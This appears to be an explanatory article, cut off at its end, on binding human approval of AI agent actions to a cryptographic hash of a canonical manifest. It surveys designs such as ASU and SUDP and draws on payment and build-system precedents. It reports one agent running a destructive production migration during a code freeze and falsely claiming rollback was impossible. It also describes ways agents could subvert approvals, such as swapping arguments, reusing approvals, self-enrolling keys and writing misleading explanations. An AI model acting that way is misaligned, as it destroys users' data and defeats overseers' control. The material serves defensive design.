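# Binding human approval to a cryptographic hash of a canonical action manifest

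## Why an approval needs to name the exact action

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command, sending an email or paying a bill, and other software carries them out. Because some of those actions are hard to undo, many agents ask a person for permission first. Binding that permission to a cryptographic hash is a way to ensure that the action that runs is the one the person approved. The software records the proposed action in full, computes a short fingerprint of that record, ties the approval to the fingerprint, and runs an action only if its fingerprint matches.

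*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), a preprint that attacks and measures approval steps, cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval at run time. In *Approval Laundering*, also a preprint, Wang (2026) describes the usual loop for coding agents. The model proposes a tool call, made up of a tool's name and its arguments, and the software around the model checks the call against its rules. If the rules do not settle the matter, a person decides. An executor, the component that performs actions, then runs an action. The security of this loop rests on the assumption, which Wang writes as an equation, that the action approved is the action executed.

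### What a stored "yes" leaves out

The simplest way to record an approval is a flag. When a person clicks "approve", the software flags the paused run as approved, and the executor later checks the flag and proceeds. The flag does not identify the command the person saw, so the run stays approved even if the arguments change before execution. A flag on a tool name is broader, since approving the shell tool once covers every later shell command. A flag on a session covers everything the agent does until the session closes.

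Kodathala and colleagues built a test gateway with one mode in which approvals do not identify a specific action, and ran scripted attacks against it. An agent that changed the arguments after approval succeeded in every trial, as did an agent that reused an old approval. Both attacks failed every time against the mode that ties each approval to a digest of the call. The approver was simulated, and the preprint describes the result as expected, because an approval that does not identify an action can always be used for another one. The trials confirm that the gateway does what its design implies, but they do not measure how often such substitutions happen in practice.

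Limiting an approval to one use does not fix the problem. Kodathala and colleagues also modelled the designs in Tamarin, a tool that either proves a property of a protocol under stated assumptions or produces an attack. The approval tied only to a run or session passed the single-use test but failed both tests of binding. Each approval allowed exactly one execution, but the agent could still choose which action to execute.

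These failures can happen without an attacker. Wang studied agents doing ordinary tasks with no hostile text in their context, and the resulting taxonomy of failures includes approvals that software carries over to a later session or a different agent without asking again. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the person meant to allow. Wang acknowledges stipulating the stricter reading, since an operator could in principle authorize future sessions in advance. If the approval is recorded only as a bare flag, nobody can determine afterwards which the person intended.

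The vaguer an approval is, the more it leaves for the agent to decide. UT Austin's lecture *Authorization you build* gives the example "fix grades and notify everyone". The agent finds out which students, values and recipients are involved only while it is already working with live credentials. The lecture also describes an incident from July 2025, when an agent on the coding platform Replit ran a destructive migration against the production database of a project the company SaaStr was building. The migration ran during a declared code freeze and wiped live records for about 1,200 executives and as many companies. A restore later worked, although the agent had reported that rollback was impossible. The freeze was only a written instruction, which the model could ignore, and no human had seen the exact migration before it ran.

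### Digests

A cryptographic hash function takes a byte string of any length and returns a short, fixed-length output called the digest. SHA-256, which both the lecture and Kodathala and colleagues use, returns 256 bits. The same bytes give the same digest on every machine, so two components can check that they hold the same record by comparing 32 bytes. Changing one character of the input gives a digest with no visible relation to the old one.

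SHA-256 is useful for approvals because it is collision resistant, meaning that finding two different inputs with the same digest is infeasible. Such pairs must exist, since there are more possible inputs than outputs, but a generic search for one takes on the order of 2^128 evaluations. Approvals need this property because the agent writes the proposal. A hostile agent could try to prepare two calls with the same digest in advance, a harmless one for the person to approve and a harmful one to run. Finding an input that matches a digest somebody else has already fixed is harder, at around 2^256 evaluations.

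A digest is computed from a record's exact bytes, so adding a space or reordering the fields changes the digest even when the action is the same. Software therefore converts the record to a canonical form, a single agreed byte sequence for each record, before hashing it. A later section covers disputes over the conversion rules.

### The check, step by step

Suppose an agent working on a shop's systems asks to run

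`python migrate.py --db orders`

A migration script changes the structure of a database, and "orders" is the database it is to change. The record of everything an approval is meant to cover is the action manifest. A first version might hold only the tool and its arguments:

```
{
  "tool": "shell",
  "arguments": ["python", "migrate.py", "--db", "orders"]
}
```

The approval and the check then go as follows.

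1. The agent proposes the call, and software outside the agent builds the manifest from it.
2. That software canonicalizes the manifest, which fixes its exact bytes.
3. It hashes those bytes with SHA-256. Call the digest h1.
4. The approver sees the proposed action and says yes. The software stores an approval that contains h1.
5. When the time comes to act, the executor builds a manifest from the call it is about to run, canonicalizes it by the same rule and hashes it again.
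6. The executor compares the new digest with the one in the approval.
7. If they are equal, it runs the command. Otherwise it refuses.

If the agent comes back with `--db customers`, the executor computes a digest, h2, that doesn't match h1, and stops. It does so whether an attacker swapped the name or the model wrote the command differently on a retry. The protection depends on the executor doing the fifth step itself. If it accepted a digest from the agent, the agent could send h1 with a different command and the check would pass. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway instead stores the manifest it showed the approver and executes that copy, so the agent's second version of the call never reaches the tool.

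An approval needs more than the digest. The approval record in the UT Austin lecture also holds the approver's authenticated identity, the time of issue, an expiry fifteen minutes later, and a nonce, a random value that the software accepts only once. Without the nonce, approval of one run of `migrate.py` would also pass the check for a second run, because the manifest and therefore the digest would be identical. Running a migration twice can be harmful. The expiry limits how long an approval can be used after the circumstances in which it was given have changed.

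The digest also has to reach every interface where a person can approve an action. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (August 2026) records that the open-source content management system's agent feature tied the decision to the reviewed turn in only one interface. A second interface, the Tool Playground, returned no digest with its approval requests. The same code path also treated a failure to save the approval as only a warning, so a destructive call could run with no record of who had allowed it.

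### Who made the approval

Anyone who has the manifest can compute h1, including the agent. A bare digest in an approval therefore identifies the action but doesn't prove who approved it, or whether anyone did. If the agent can write to where approvals are stored, it can record an approval of h1 itself.

A message authentication code, or MAC, closes that gap with a secret key. The software computes a short tag from the key and the message, here the approval with its digest, and a checker with the same key recomputes the tag. Nobody can produce a valid tag without the key. Wang's prototype works this way, using a keyed token that covers seven fields: the person, the agent, the session, the tool, the arguments, the scope and the expiry. A mediating process issues the token, and the protocol never gives the agent the key. Wang discloses that the pilot deployment still had a narrower weakness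 in how it stored the key on disk, which matters because a MAC is secure only if its key is kept secret.

Everyone who can check a MAC tag can also make one. If the shop's operator later shows an auditor a valid tag for h1, the auditor learns only that someone with the key made it, and that could be the operator. With a digital signature, the approver's device signs with a private key that never leaves the device, and anyone can verify the result with the matching public key. Kodathala and colleagues use a passkey on the user's phone for this purpose. When they replaced the passkey with a shared-key MAC in their Tamarin model, binding and single use still held, and the only property to fail was non-repudiation, the ability of an outsider to verify who signed. An operator who needs only to stop substitutions inside one system can reasonably use a MAC. The added complexity of a signature is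 justified when somebody outside has to rely on the record. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an IETF Internet-Draft, describes signed approval records that remain usable outside the operator's own systems.

Neither code shows whether the action is a good idea. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) points out that signatures and logs in general cannot prove in advance that an action will be correct, safe or compliant with policy. A valid signature over h1 shows that the key on the approver's device signed the digest of this migration, but the migration may still be a mistake.

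### What has to be out of the agent's reach

All of this assumes that the agent, which may be mistaken or fully compromised, cannot reach the executor or the channel through which the approver sees and answers the request. Kodathala and colleagues extend the agent's reach beyond the model to its context, its tools, every surface it can read or write, and the machine it runs on, including any credentials stored there. They trust the gateway host, the user's device and the passkey on it.

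The source of an approval matters as much as the location of the key. Kodathala and colleagues retell a case from the red-team study *Agents of Chaos* in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the person requesting the reset, who was not the owner and was writing in the same conversation. A digest would have identified the reset exactly but would not have changed the outcome, because the agent accepted an answer from anyone in the channel. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an earlier system by Kodathala, addresses this kind of problem by making decisions on a separate machine, checking a MAC on each message from the human sender, and keeping secrets off the agent's host.

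The assumption is hard to meet. An approval prompt in a terminal on the agent's own machine may not satisfy it. An agent with its own database credentials can call the database directly and skip the executor, and then no approval scheme helps.

### The precedent in payments

Bank payments have had a rule of this kind, called dynamic linking, for years. For electronic payments made at a distance, Article 5 of Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389 (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018) requires the payment provider to tell the payer the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to that amount and payee, the code the provider accepts must correspond to them, and any change to either invalidates the code. These requirements closely parallel the seven steps above: show the action, bind the approval to it, check for differences, and refuse if there are any.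 The provider must also protect the integrity of what the payer sees throughout the process.

A hash is one of several ways to comply with the regulation, whose recitals allow one-time passwords, digital signatures or other cryptographic assertions. The regulation also allows approval of a batch of payments, for which the code must be specific to the total amount and the specified payees. This is an early example of a grant, an approval that covers a bounded class of later actions.

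The rule rests on the EU's second Payment Services Directive, which is due for replacement. The Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU adopted its position on the new package on 29 October 2026 and that the texts now await the European Parliament. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) gives 14 December 2026 as the indicative date for the plenary vote and late 2028 or 2029 as the expected start for most provisions. Until the new rules apply, the directive and the 2018 requirements under it remain in effect.

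The lawmakers had an advantage that designers of agents lack. A payment has two fields that matter most to the payer, and the regulation could simply list them. Even so, the list left room for argument: a question to the European Banking Authority, 

The EBA's *Definition of payee for dynamic linking* addresses whether calculating the code requires the payee's whole identifier or only a meaningful part of it.

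For `python migrate.py --db orders`, the choice of what the digest should cover is much wider. The manifest above holds a tool and four arguments. If someone edits `migrate.py` after the approval, the command stays the same, the executor computes h1 again, and a different migration runs with a valid approval. If "orders" pointed to a test database when the person approved the command and points to the live one an hour later, h1 still matches. One approach accepts this and binds the approval to the exact call, which software can record completely and a person can read. Another also covers the files, programs and settings that the call depends on. A third would bind the approval to the change to the database itself, however the agent makes it. All three can use the same hash function and the same seven steps, and they differ only in what the digest covers.

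## The case for binding approval to the exact call

The narrowest of the three approaches hashes what the executor is about to send: the tool's name, every argument, and the identities behind the request. The first manifest for the shop's migration held only the tool and its arguments. With identities and an expiry added, it might look like this:

```
{
  "tool": "shell",
  "arguments": ["python", "migrate.py", "--db", "orders"],
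  "user": "dana",
  "agent": "shop-agent",
  "session": "s-114",
  "expires": "2026-10-07T15:30:00Z"
}
```

The identities matter because a person may approve a command from one requester but not from another. Dana may let the shop's agent migrate "orders" this afternoon without meaning to let a colleague's agent do it tonight. The second request has a different digest, so her approval doesn't cover it.

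The main advantage of this approach is that it requires no prediction. The executor already has the tool's name and arguments because it needs them to make the call, and it can hash them without knowing what `migrate.py` does. Comparing the digests involves no threshold to tune, and a hostile agent can't change the result through persuasion.

*What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) describes a prototype for coding agents that contains a hash check and an analyzer that tries to predict what a command would do. The hash check refused all three substitutions that Weng tried, which Weng presents as a demonstration of correctness, not an empirical finding. The analyzer undoes encodings, reads the scripts that a command refers to, and looks for behavior such as running code from the network. It marked 87.0% of 28,798 examples of normal command-line use from a community catalogue as impossible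 to inspect, mostly because the tool was missing from its list of trusted tools. The preprint is unreviewed and the prototype is only about 500 lines of Python. A larger analyzer would presumably do better, but the hash check needs no list of trusted tools and works the same way for a tool that nobody has analyzed.

Binding approval to the exact call also takes little computing time. In the gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built, a call that needs approval comes back to the agent in a median of 3.5 milliseconds, and checking the approver's signature takes another 3.4. They measured both on a laptop and excluded network delay and the much longer time a person takes to decide.

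An exact record can also be informative. The slides from UT Austin include an example for publishing a make-up quiz. The record lists the course, the quiz, the one student who may take it, the opening and closing times, and a SHA-256 digest of the questions. It also lists two preconditions, that the quiz is unpublished and that it has no attempts.

### The ASU protocol

The gateway, ASU (Agent Step-Up), is the most thoroughly analyzed design of this kind. Kodathala and colleagues describe it as deliberately conventional, since they built it as a reference for testing attacks. Its manifest, which they call an "effect descriptor", mostly records the call rather than the resulting change, so ASU belongs with exact-call binding.

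The agent holds only a session token. It sends the gateway a tool call and, optionally, a free-text explanation. The gateway turns the call, without the explanation, into a descriptor containing the tool, a broad class such as "read", "pay" or "exec", the arguments with their types, and every target. The descriptor also holds the user, session, agent, claimed origin of the request, and times of issue and expiry.

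Each tool has a closed list of permitted arguments, and the gateway denies any call that includes an argument not on the list. A call may carry only one amount, and the gateway never adds amounts together. These rules prevent an error in which a check sums every field that looks like an amount, so that a payment of 10,000 accompanied by a "total" of −10,000 is counted as zero.

Next, the gateway canonicalizes the descriptor with the published JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS) and computes the SHA-256 digest, h, of the result. A policy then determines whether to allow the call, deny it or ask the user. If the user must be asked, the gateway stores the descriptor and gives the agent only an opaque approval identifier.

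The user opens the approval page on a phone. The page comes directly from the gateway and shows an approval card generated from the stored descriptor. If the user approves, the phone receives this challenge to sign:

```
c = SHA-256( JCS( { tag, digest: h, approval_id, nonce, grant_digest } ) )
```

The digest ties the signature to the action, and the approval identifier and nonce tie it to this request. The tag is a fixed string that marks the signature as an ASU approval. The last field is null unless the user has also agreed to a grant covering similar later calls.

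Putting these fields in a JSON object avoids ambiguity. If the gateway joined the values end to end, identifier "12" with nonce "3" would produce the same bytes as identifier "1" with nonce "23", and one signature would be valid for both.

The phone uses the user's passkey to sign the challenge and the web address of the page that requested the signature. The gateway checks the signature against the user's public key, checks that the address is its own, and requires the phone to have verified the user, for example by fingerprint or PIN. It keeps the result as a receipt.

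The agent then retries the call with the approval identifier. The gateway changes the approval's state from "approved" to "consumed" in an indivisible step, so two simultaneous retries can't both succeed. It then executes the stored descriptor, or refuses if the agent has sent different arguments.

ASU also has a mode in which the gateway issues a short-lived signed token instead of executing anything. The token contains h, the intended recipient, an expiry and a single-use identifier, and the service that owns the resource checks these itself. The shop's database service could then refuse any migration without a valid token.

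### What the formal proof covers

Kodathala and colleagues modelled ASU in Tamarin along with six weaker variants. The agent chooses every call and every explanation, can send the gateway any message, and sees everything it returns. The team stated 53 lemmas, which are claims for Tamarin to prove or refute. All 53 came out as the team expected, including many it expected to fail. For ASU itself, Tamarin proved that an action runs only if the user approved that action beforehand, that each approval leads to at most one execution, and that an outsider with only the public key will accept only what the user's device signed. These results hold for any number of sessions.

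Some of them depend on up to three hypotheses. The team removed each hypothesis in turn without changing the conclusions, and Tamarin found an attack every time.

The first hypothesis is that the user decides from the trusted part of the card and ignores the agent's explanation. If the user relies on the explanation instead, the agent can write "send 5 to alice" beside a payment of 500 to an attacker, and the user will approve it. The signature still covers the true digest, so the user ends up with a valid receipt for a payment they never meant to make.

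The second is closed enrollment, which means that only the person holding the device can register a user's first passkey. Its failure does the most damage. If an agent can register its own passkey for a user who has none, it can approve its own calls, and Tamarin then refutes the claims about signatures and grants as well as the claim about what the user approved. ASU fixes this by requiring a one-time token for the first passkey and delivering it outside the agent's channels.

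The third assumption is that the approval page shows the user the same action that the key signs. A phone doesn't display the challenge it signs, so a compromised page could show one action and obtain a signature for another. Without this assumption, an outsider can still verify that the key signed a given digest, but can't conclude that the user saw the corresponding action. The agent can't mount this attack itself, because the gateway serves the page and refuses the agent's token there. The remaining risk is that the gateway's page is compromised, which a better hash wouldn't prevent.

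Single use needs none of the three, and neither does the cap on how often a grant can be used.

The proof covers a model, not the gateway's roughly 5,600 lines of Python. It assumes that SHA-256 is collision resistant and that two different descriptors never produce the same card. The team checked the second assumption with automated tests of the code, which are weaker evidence than a proof. The preprint is unreviewed, but the models are public and anyone can repeat the full run in about three minutes.

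### Who signs, and who can check later

Several designs from 2026 bind approval to a hash of one exact action, and Kodathala and colleagues don't claim to have invented the approach. The designs differ mainly in the evidence they leave behind.

The closest is the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, which Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, designed for agents that need passwords or API keys. In SUDP the agent never holds the database password, so it can't use it to skip the executor. The agent proposes an operation, and a separate component called the custodian stores the password and uses it on the agent's behalf. The user's device signs the value

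```
β = H( label ‖ r ‖ H(o) )
```

where ‖ means joining end to end. The operation o states the kind of action, its target and limits, who may carry it out, who may receive any secret that leaves the custodian, when it expires and how many times it may run. The token r is a random value that the custodian issues for a single use. The custodian discards r at the first attempt even if a later check fails, so nobody can retry with the same signature.

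In SUDP, the user's device also produces a key when it signs an approval, and the custodian can't decrypt the stored password without that key. Someone who steals the custodian's storage therefore learns nothing useful. Someone who can read its memory during an operation could still learn the password, and Yu and colleagues rely on protected hardware to prevent that. They give proofs for the other six of their seven security properties. They also report less than a millisecond of overhead per call, although Kodathala and colleagues say the work has no empirical evaluation.

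Microsoft (2026) announced its Agent Governance Toolkit in April, with approval workflows that can require several approvers. The toolkit's ADR 0030, an architecture decision record that the project accepted in June, specifies approvals for exact actions. Kodathala and colleagues report that the software hashes the whole action, consumes each approval once at execution, and fails closed. A language model's output can't stand in for a human approval. The researchers tested the code and found it the strongest third-party design, although it has a documented departure from JCS in how it writes some numbers and doesn't limit pending requests.

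ADR 0030 keeps a log in which each entry depends on the hash of the one before, which makes later edits detectable. It doesn't include a signature by the approver, so an auditor still has to trust the operator to have recorded the approval truthfully.

Weng defines Consent Integrity, adapted from the "what you see is what you sign" principle for digital signatures. It requires that a trusted mediator generate the display from the action itself, that the display include the facts relevant to security, that the agent be unable to draw anything on the display or answer it, and that no other action run under the approval. Weng's prototype implements the analysis, the display and the hash check. It assumes that the channel to the user is protected and that every action passes through the mediator. It also has no approver signature, so the hash controls what runs but gives an outsider nothing to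 verify.

The EP authorization receipts from the previous section exist solely for later verification. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), which proposes them, is an individual Internet-Draft with no standing as an IETF standard. Its front matter permits citation only as "work in progress", and the August version expires on 10 February 2027.

In this scheme, the approver signs a record that contains digests of the action and the policy in force, identifies the system that will act on the approval, and includes a nonce and an expiry. If the policy changes after the approver signs, the approval does not satisfy the new policy. When an action needs several approvers, each signed record also includes a random value shared by all approvers in that round. Without that value, someone could present valid signatures from two separate rounds as one complete set.

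Schrock sorts approval keys into three kinds by who holds them. The recommended kind stays in the approver's device, as in ASU. The second is held in software the approver controls, and the third belongs to the operator, who authenticates the approver and then signs on their behalf. Schrock wants verifiers to treat a signature made with the third kind as a statement by the operator. If a gateway signs "Dana approved this", its signature proves that the gateway issued the statement but doesn't prove that Dana approved anything.

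| Design | Who signs the approval | Key | Who can check it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASU | The user's phone | Passkey | Anyone with the user's public key |
| SUDP | The user's device | Key held in the device | The custodian, or anyone with the public key and the signed fields |
| ADR 0030 | Nobody | None | Anyone willing to trust the operator's log |
| Consent Integrity | Nobody | None | Nobody outside the system |
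| Approval receipt, device key | The approver's device | Key held in the device | Anyone who trusts the organization's directory and log |
| Approval receipt, operator key | The operator | Operator's key | The same people, but only as the operator's word |

Even a device key doesn't identify a person, so Schrock's scheme uses a directory to link keys to named approvers. Whoever controls the directory can register their own key under Dana's name. This is the enrollment problem from the Tamarin analysis, with the operator in place of the agent. Schrock proposes that the approver's organization sign the directory with a key the operator doesn't control. If the operator runs the directory, each new entry needs a second signature from an administrator at the organization or a group of existing approvers.

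### Guessing the action behind a digest

Records that outsiders can check create a privacy problem because they include the digest. A reader who knows that there are only a few possible inputs can try them all, even though nobody can run SHA-256 backwards. Suppose someone sees h1, the digest of the simple manifest, in a published log and knows that the shop has a dozen databases. They can write a manifest for each database, hash them all and see which digest matches h1. An eight-digit account number has 100 million possible values, which an ordinary computer can hash in minutes.

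The remedy is to add a random value, called a salt, to the record before hashing it. With a salt of 128 random bits, the reader would have to try up to 2^128 salts for every candidate account. Schrock allows sensitive values to appear in the action record as salted hashes if the executing system can recompute them, so that system needs the salt. The approver's device needs the actual account number to show more than a meaningless string.

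The salt must stay secret from anyone who shouldn't learn the value, unlike in password storage, where the salt is usually stored next to the hash. A visible salt stops an attacker from using one precomputed table of guesses against every password, but anyone who can see it can still find a single value by trying all the candidates.

The nonce in ASU's challenge doesn't solve the problem, because ASU computes h before the nonce comes in, and a third party who checks the receipt has to know h. The random salt needs to be inside the record that h covers. The software has to create the salt once and store it with the manifest, because an executor that picked a new one at execution time would compute a different digest and refuse a valid approval.

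### One prompt per call

One objection to exact binding is that it asks for approval too often. Dana's approval of `--db orders` doesn't cover `--db customers`, even if she thinks of both as the same job. With twelve databases, she would get twelve prompts. People who get many prompts tend to stop reading them, so she could end up approving calls she hasn't checked.

Many calls don't need a prompt, which weakens the objection. Kodathala and colleagues ran 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, and the designs with exact binding needed an average of 0.75 prompts per task. That figure depends on the policy for which calls need a prompt, and selecting those calls still requires prediction.

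The hash check avoids prediction, but deciding when to ask for approval requires it, and Weng's prototype shows how awkward that decision is. The prototype lets a command through without a prompt if the tool is on its trusted list and the analyzer finds nothing worrying. In testing, it let through 10.0% of 1,330 documented ways of misusing ordinary Unix tools, all using trusted tools. Most of these were writes to scratch directories, but 21 were more serious, such as escapes from an editor into other commands. On the catalogue of normal use, the same settings produced a prompt for 95.9% of commands. A longer trusted list would reduce the prompts but let more misuse through.

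Batching reduces the number of prompts while keeping approval exact. In SUDP the user can sign one digest that covers an ordered list of operations, so Dana would see a single card listing twelve migrations. This works only if all twelve calls are fixed in advance. Often they aren't, because an agent's next call tends to depend on the result of the last one.

A grant covers calls that the agent hasn't made yet. When an ASU user ticks "allow similar" on an approval card, the gateway builds a grant from the action on that card and includes the grant's digest in the challenge that the phone signs. The grant fixes every argument at its approved value unless it explicitly allows that argument to vary. Only amounts, up to a cap, and free text, up to a length limit, can vary, so recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses are always fixed. Each grant applies to one tool in one session and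 has a maximum number of uses, a total limit and an expiry.

If Dana approves a $60 payment to a supplier and ticks the box, the agent can pay the same supplier again, up to the cap, without asking. A Tamarin proof shows that a payment under a grant always goes to the approved recipient with the approved tool and never exceeds the approved amount, again assuming the three hypotheses. The default policy adds a limit of five non-read actions, or $200, in ten minutes. Beyond that, the gateway asks for approval again even if a grant covers the action, which stops an agent from splitting a large payment into small ones.

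Free text is the least constrained part, because the proof doesn't cover it and the gateway checks only its length. A grant for status emails to a colleague fixes the colleague's address but leaves their content to the agent. Grants wouldn't help with the twelve migrations either, since a database name is neither an amount nor free text. SUDP is more permissive about repetition. The user can allow unlimited uses, which Yu and colleagues suggest for low-risk patterns such as reading an inbox.

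Whether grants make approval safer depends on how carefully people read the one card that creates them. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an agent that tries to use a grant for status emails to reach a new recipient. They compared ASU with a similar approval screen that offers no grants. For a simulated approver who read the main fields but sometimes overlooked a changed recipient, the attack succeeded 20% of the time without grants and 0% with them. It sometimes succeeded without grants because the email to the new recipient appeared as one more ordinary card.

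Grants raised the attack's success rate from 0.30 to 0.70 for a careless approver, which approves without reading 30% of the time. Kodathala and colleagues attribute the increase to the fact that carelessly approving a grant also approves its later uses. These rates come from 20 trials per setting and from error rates that the team assumed, so they can't be used to predict how real users would fare. The direction is plausible, since a grant combines several decisions into one, so a mistake there can do more harm.

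Fewer prompts would justify this risk, but evidence that grants reduce prompts is missing. In a separate simulation of tired approvers, grants made no difference because none of the AgentDojo tasks repeated a similar action.

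## The case for also binding files, programs and environment

When someone runs `python migrate.py --db orders`, the statements that change the database come from `migrate.py` and the files it loads. The operating system determines which program "python" refers to, and the script may look up "orders" in its settings. Approving the exact call fixes the text of the command, but the script, the files it loads, the program and the settings can still change. The broader approach therefore adds the execution inputs to the manifest. These are the programs, files, environment variables and working directory that lie outside the call but determine what it does.

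Wang writes E(c, σ) for the effects of a call c on a machine in state σ, where σ includes the machine's installed scripts, settings and program search paths. A digest of the call fixes c but not σ.

A coding agent can easily change σ by accident, because its job is to edit files. After Dana has read `migrate.py` and approved the migration, the agent may fix a bug in the script before the command runs.

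### The completed manifest

Suppose the shop's script connects to the server given in an environment variable, `DB_HOST`, and then applies the SQL files in a directory called `migrations`. A fuller manifest for the same command could look like this, with invented and shortened digests:

```
{
  "tool": "shell",
  "schema_version": 3,
  "arguments": {
    "argv": ["python", "migrate.py", "--db", "orders"],
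    "timeout_seconds": 600
  },
  "executable": {
    "path": "/usr/bin/python3.12",
    "sha256": "9c41..."
  },
  "inputs": {
    "migrate.py": "7d1a...",
    "migrations/": "c03e..."
  },
  "working_directory": "/srv/shop",
  "environment": {
    "DB_HOST": "db-test.shop.internal",
    "PATH": "/usr/bin:/bin"
  },
  "target": {
    "server_key": "51fb...",
    "database": "orders",
    "last_migration": 41
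  },
  "user": "u-2087",
  "agent": "shop-agent",
  "session": "s-114",
  "expires": "2026-10-07T15:30:00Z"
}
```

Any edit to `migrate.py` now changes the script's digest and therefore the manifest's digest, so the executor rejects the command.

The `DB_HOST` environment variable determines which database the migration changes. If a deployment script switches it to the live server after Dana approves, the digests no longer match. But a network administrator can redirect the host name to another machine, so the manifest also holds a digest of the server's public key. The executor has to configure the migration script's own connection to accept only this key, because a check before the run would cover a different connection.

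The number 41 identifies the last migration applied to the database. If a colleague applies another one before the script runs, Dana's approval lapses, since the script would start from a structure she didn't have in mind. The preconditions in UT Austin's quiz record serve the same purpose.

The software outside the agent has to collect all these values itself. If the executor hashes `migrate.py` and then starts Python, it won't notice a change made after the hash but before Python opens the file. To prevent this, the executor can copy the inputs to a place where the agent can't write, hash the copy, and run it. The ASU gateway already handles the call itself this way.

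Each field is there to prevent a particular error:

| Field | What to record | Error if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and schema version | The tool's name and the version of its argument definitions | An update changes the meaning of an argument, and an old approval covers the new meaning |
| Arguments | Every argument with its type, including defaults the agent left out | A default changes from "dry run" to "real run" after the approval |
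| Executable | The full path of the program and a digest of its contents | Another program with the same name runs |
| Input files | A tree of digests covering scripts and data | Someone edits the script, and the same command does something else |
| Environment | The variables the program receives | A variable sends the program to another database |
| Working directory | The real path, with links followed | `migrate.py` refers to a file of the same name in another directory |
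| Target identity | An account id, host key, commit id or record version | A display name or alias comes to refer to a different account or server |
| Principal | A stable id for the person behind the request | One person's request runs under an approval meant for another's |
| Agent | The id of the agent that makes the call | A helper agent uses an approval given to the main agent |
| Session | The id of the current session | An approval carries over to later work |

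In the example, the agent's call did not specify a timeout, so the software filled in the tool's default of 600 seconds. Defaults inside the script, such as how many rows it changes at a time, do not need separate fields because the script's digest already covers them.

### What to leave out

Every extra field can cause a false mismatch, in which the same action produces two different digests and the executor refuses a valid approval. The agent's explanation of the call is the clearest thing to leave out, as ASU does, because it doesn't affect what runs and a model may well word it differently on a retry. Log identifiers and retry counters should stay out for the same reason. File modification times usually should too, except with build tools that read them to decide what to do, since for those tools they are inputs.

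Passwords and keys affect what happens but shouldn't appear in the manifest, because people read it and systems store it. The manifest can instead hold a reference and a version number, such as version 7 of the orders database password. Changing a credential then changes the digest.

Environment variables are harder to sort because a process on an ordinary machine inherits dozens of them, and most have no effect on any given command. *Bazel Knowledge* (2024) describes a developer who found the build tool Bazel repeatedly recompiling the same large component and traced the cause to PATH, the variable that lists the directories to search for programs. Bazel included PATH in its record of each step, so adding a directory made it treat the step as new, even when the change was irrelevant. This slows a build, and in an approval system it gives Dana another prompt with nothing on it that she would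 recognize as different.

Leaving an inherited variable out of the manifest is safe only if the program can't read it. The executor can guarantee this by starting the program with only the recorded variables. In the example, the migration receives only `DB_HOST` and `PATH`, so a change to any other variable on the machine doesn't cause a mismatch or reach the script.

### The precedent in build systems

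Build systems, which turn source code into finished programs, faced this problem long before AI agents did. To save time, they reuse the stored result of an earlier step if nothing relevant has changed. Each step therefore needs a name that changes whenever its result could change. According to the blog jmmv.dev (2025), Bazel makes this name from the command line, hashes of the input files and the configuration of the environment. The input files include the tool's own files, so for a step that runs the compiler `cc`, both the compiler and the source code are inputs.

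Bazel and similar tools can send steps to other machines through a protocol called the Remote Execution API. Its specification, available on pkg.go.dev (2024), defines an Action as all the information needed to reproduce an execution. With H for the hash function, its digest comes together roughly like this:

```
file       = H( contents )
directory  = H( sorted names, each with the digest of its contents )
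command    = H( arguments, environment variables, working directory, outputs )
action     = H( command, top directory, platform, timeout, ... )
```

The Action contains the digests of the command and the top directory, and it holds the platform requirements, such as the operating system, directly. Because each directory record contains the digests of everything inside it, a single digest covers the whole tree. Changing one line of an SQL file in the shop's `migrations` directory changes that file's digest, the digest of `migrations`, and every digest above it. Comparing two trees from the top down quickly finds the file that differs.

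The specification requires clients to sort environment variables by name and files by path, so that equivalent records give the same digest. The digest also covers the timeout. Otherwise, a client that set too short a timeout could receive a stored result from a run with a longer one and never learn about the mistake. The same reasoning applies to approvals, because a seemingly minor argument can decide whether the action succeeds.

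Before the command starts, the build machine fetches the files in the declared tree from a store that looks up each file by its digest. The command therefore runs on the bytes that the digest describes, not on whatever a path points to at the time. This is the copy-and-run fix from the migration example, and build systems have used it at scale.

The comparison does not extend to the action's target. A build step should only produce files, and the API returns the outputs that the client listed and discards any others. It has no field for the identity of a remote database, because a step that changed one would be misusing the system. An approval manifest has to add the target's identity.

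### Inputs that escape the list

Bazel's developers aim for builds that always give the same output for the same source code and configuration, whatever else is on the machine, a property Bazel's documentation calls hermeticity. It is difficult to achieve even for people who have worked on it for years. In *On Build Hermeticity in Bazel-based Build Systems*, Zheng, Adams and Hassan analyzed 150 million file system calls from the builds of 70 open-source projects and studied 2,439 dependency packages that were not hermetic.

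The specification itself allows some leaks, because it leaves the available system libraries, programs and mounted file systems to each implementation and lets the machine that runs the command add its own default environment variables. Individual build rules can also leak. According to Tweag's *How to keep a Bazel project hermetic?* (2022), Bazel's built-in rules for C and C++ were notorious for using whatever compiler they found through PATH.

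VirtusLab's *6.2.1 How Remote Cache Keys Work*, a chapter of a consultancy's book on Bazel, illustrates the consequence with a code generator that declares its template, program and arguments but also reads an undeclared file, `/etc/company-region`. Two machines with different region files compute the same digest for the step, so one can receive the other's output. The hash function worked correctly, since the declared inputs are equal. The list of inputs was incomplete, which a stronger hash wouldn't fix.

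The usual remedy is to enforce the list. Bazel's documentation recommends building in a container that holds only the source tree and an explicit set of tools, so that a forgotten dependency breaks the build with an error message. VirtusLab's *3.2.6 Hermeticity Settings* also recommends blocking network access and keeping the user's environment variables out of the build. Some leaks remain, for example from tools that read system state, and the chapter suggests finding them by running two clean builds and comparing the logs.

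The shop's executor could do the same by starting the migration in a container with the recorded files and a connection to the recorded server. A missing entry would then cause an error instead of going unnoticed. But unlike a build, a migration that stops halfway can leave the database in a bad state, and nobody can run it twice on live data to compare logs. The operator would have to look for missing inputs in advance, on a copy of the database.

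### What OpenClaw binds

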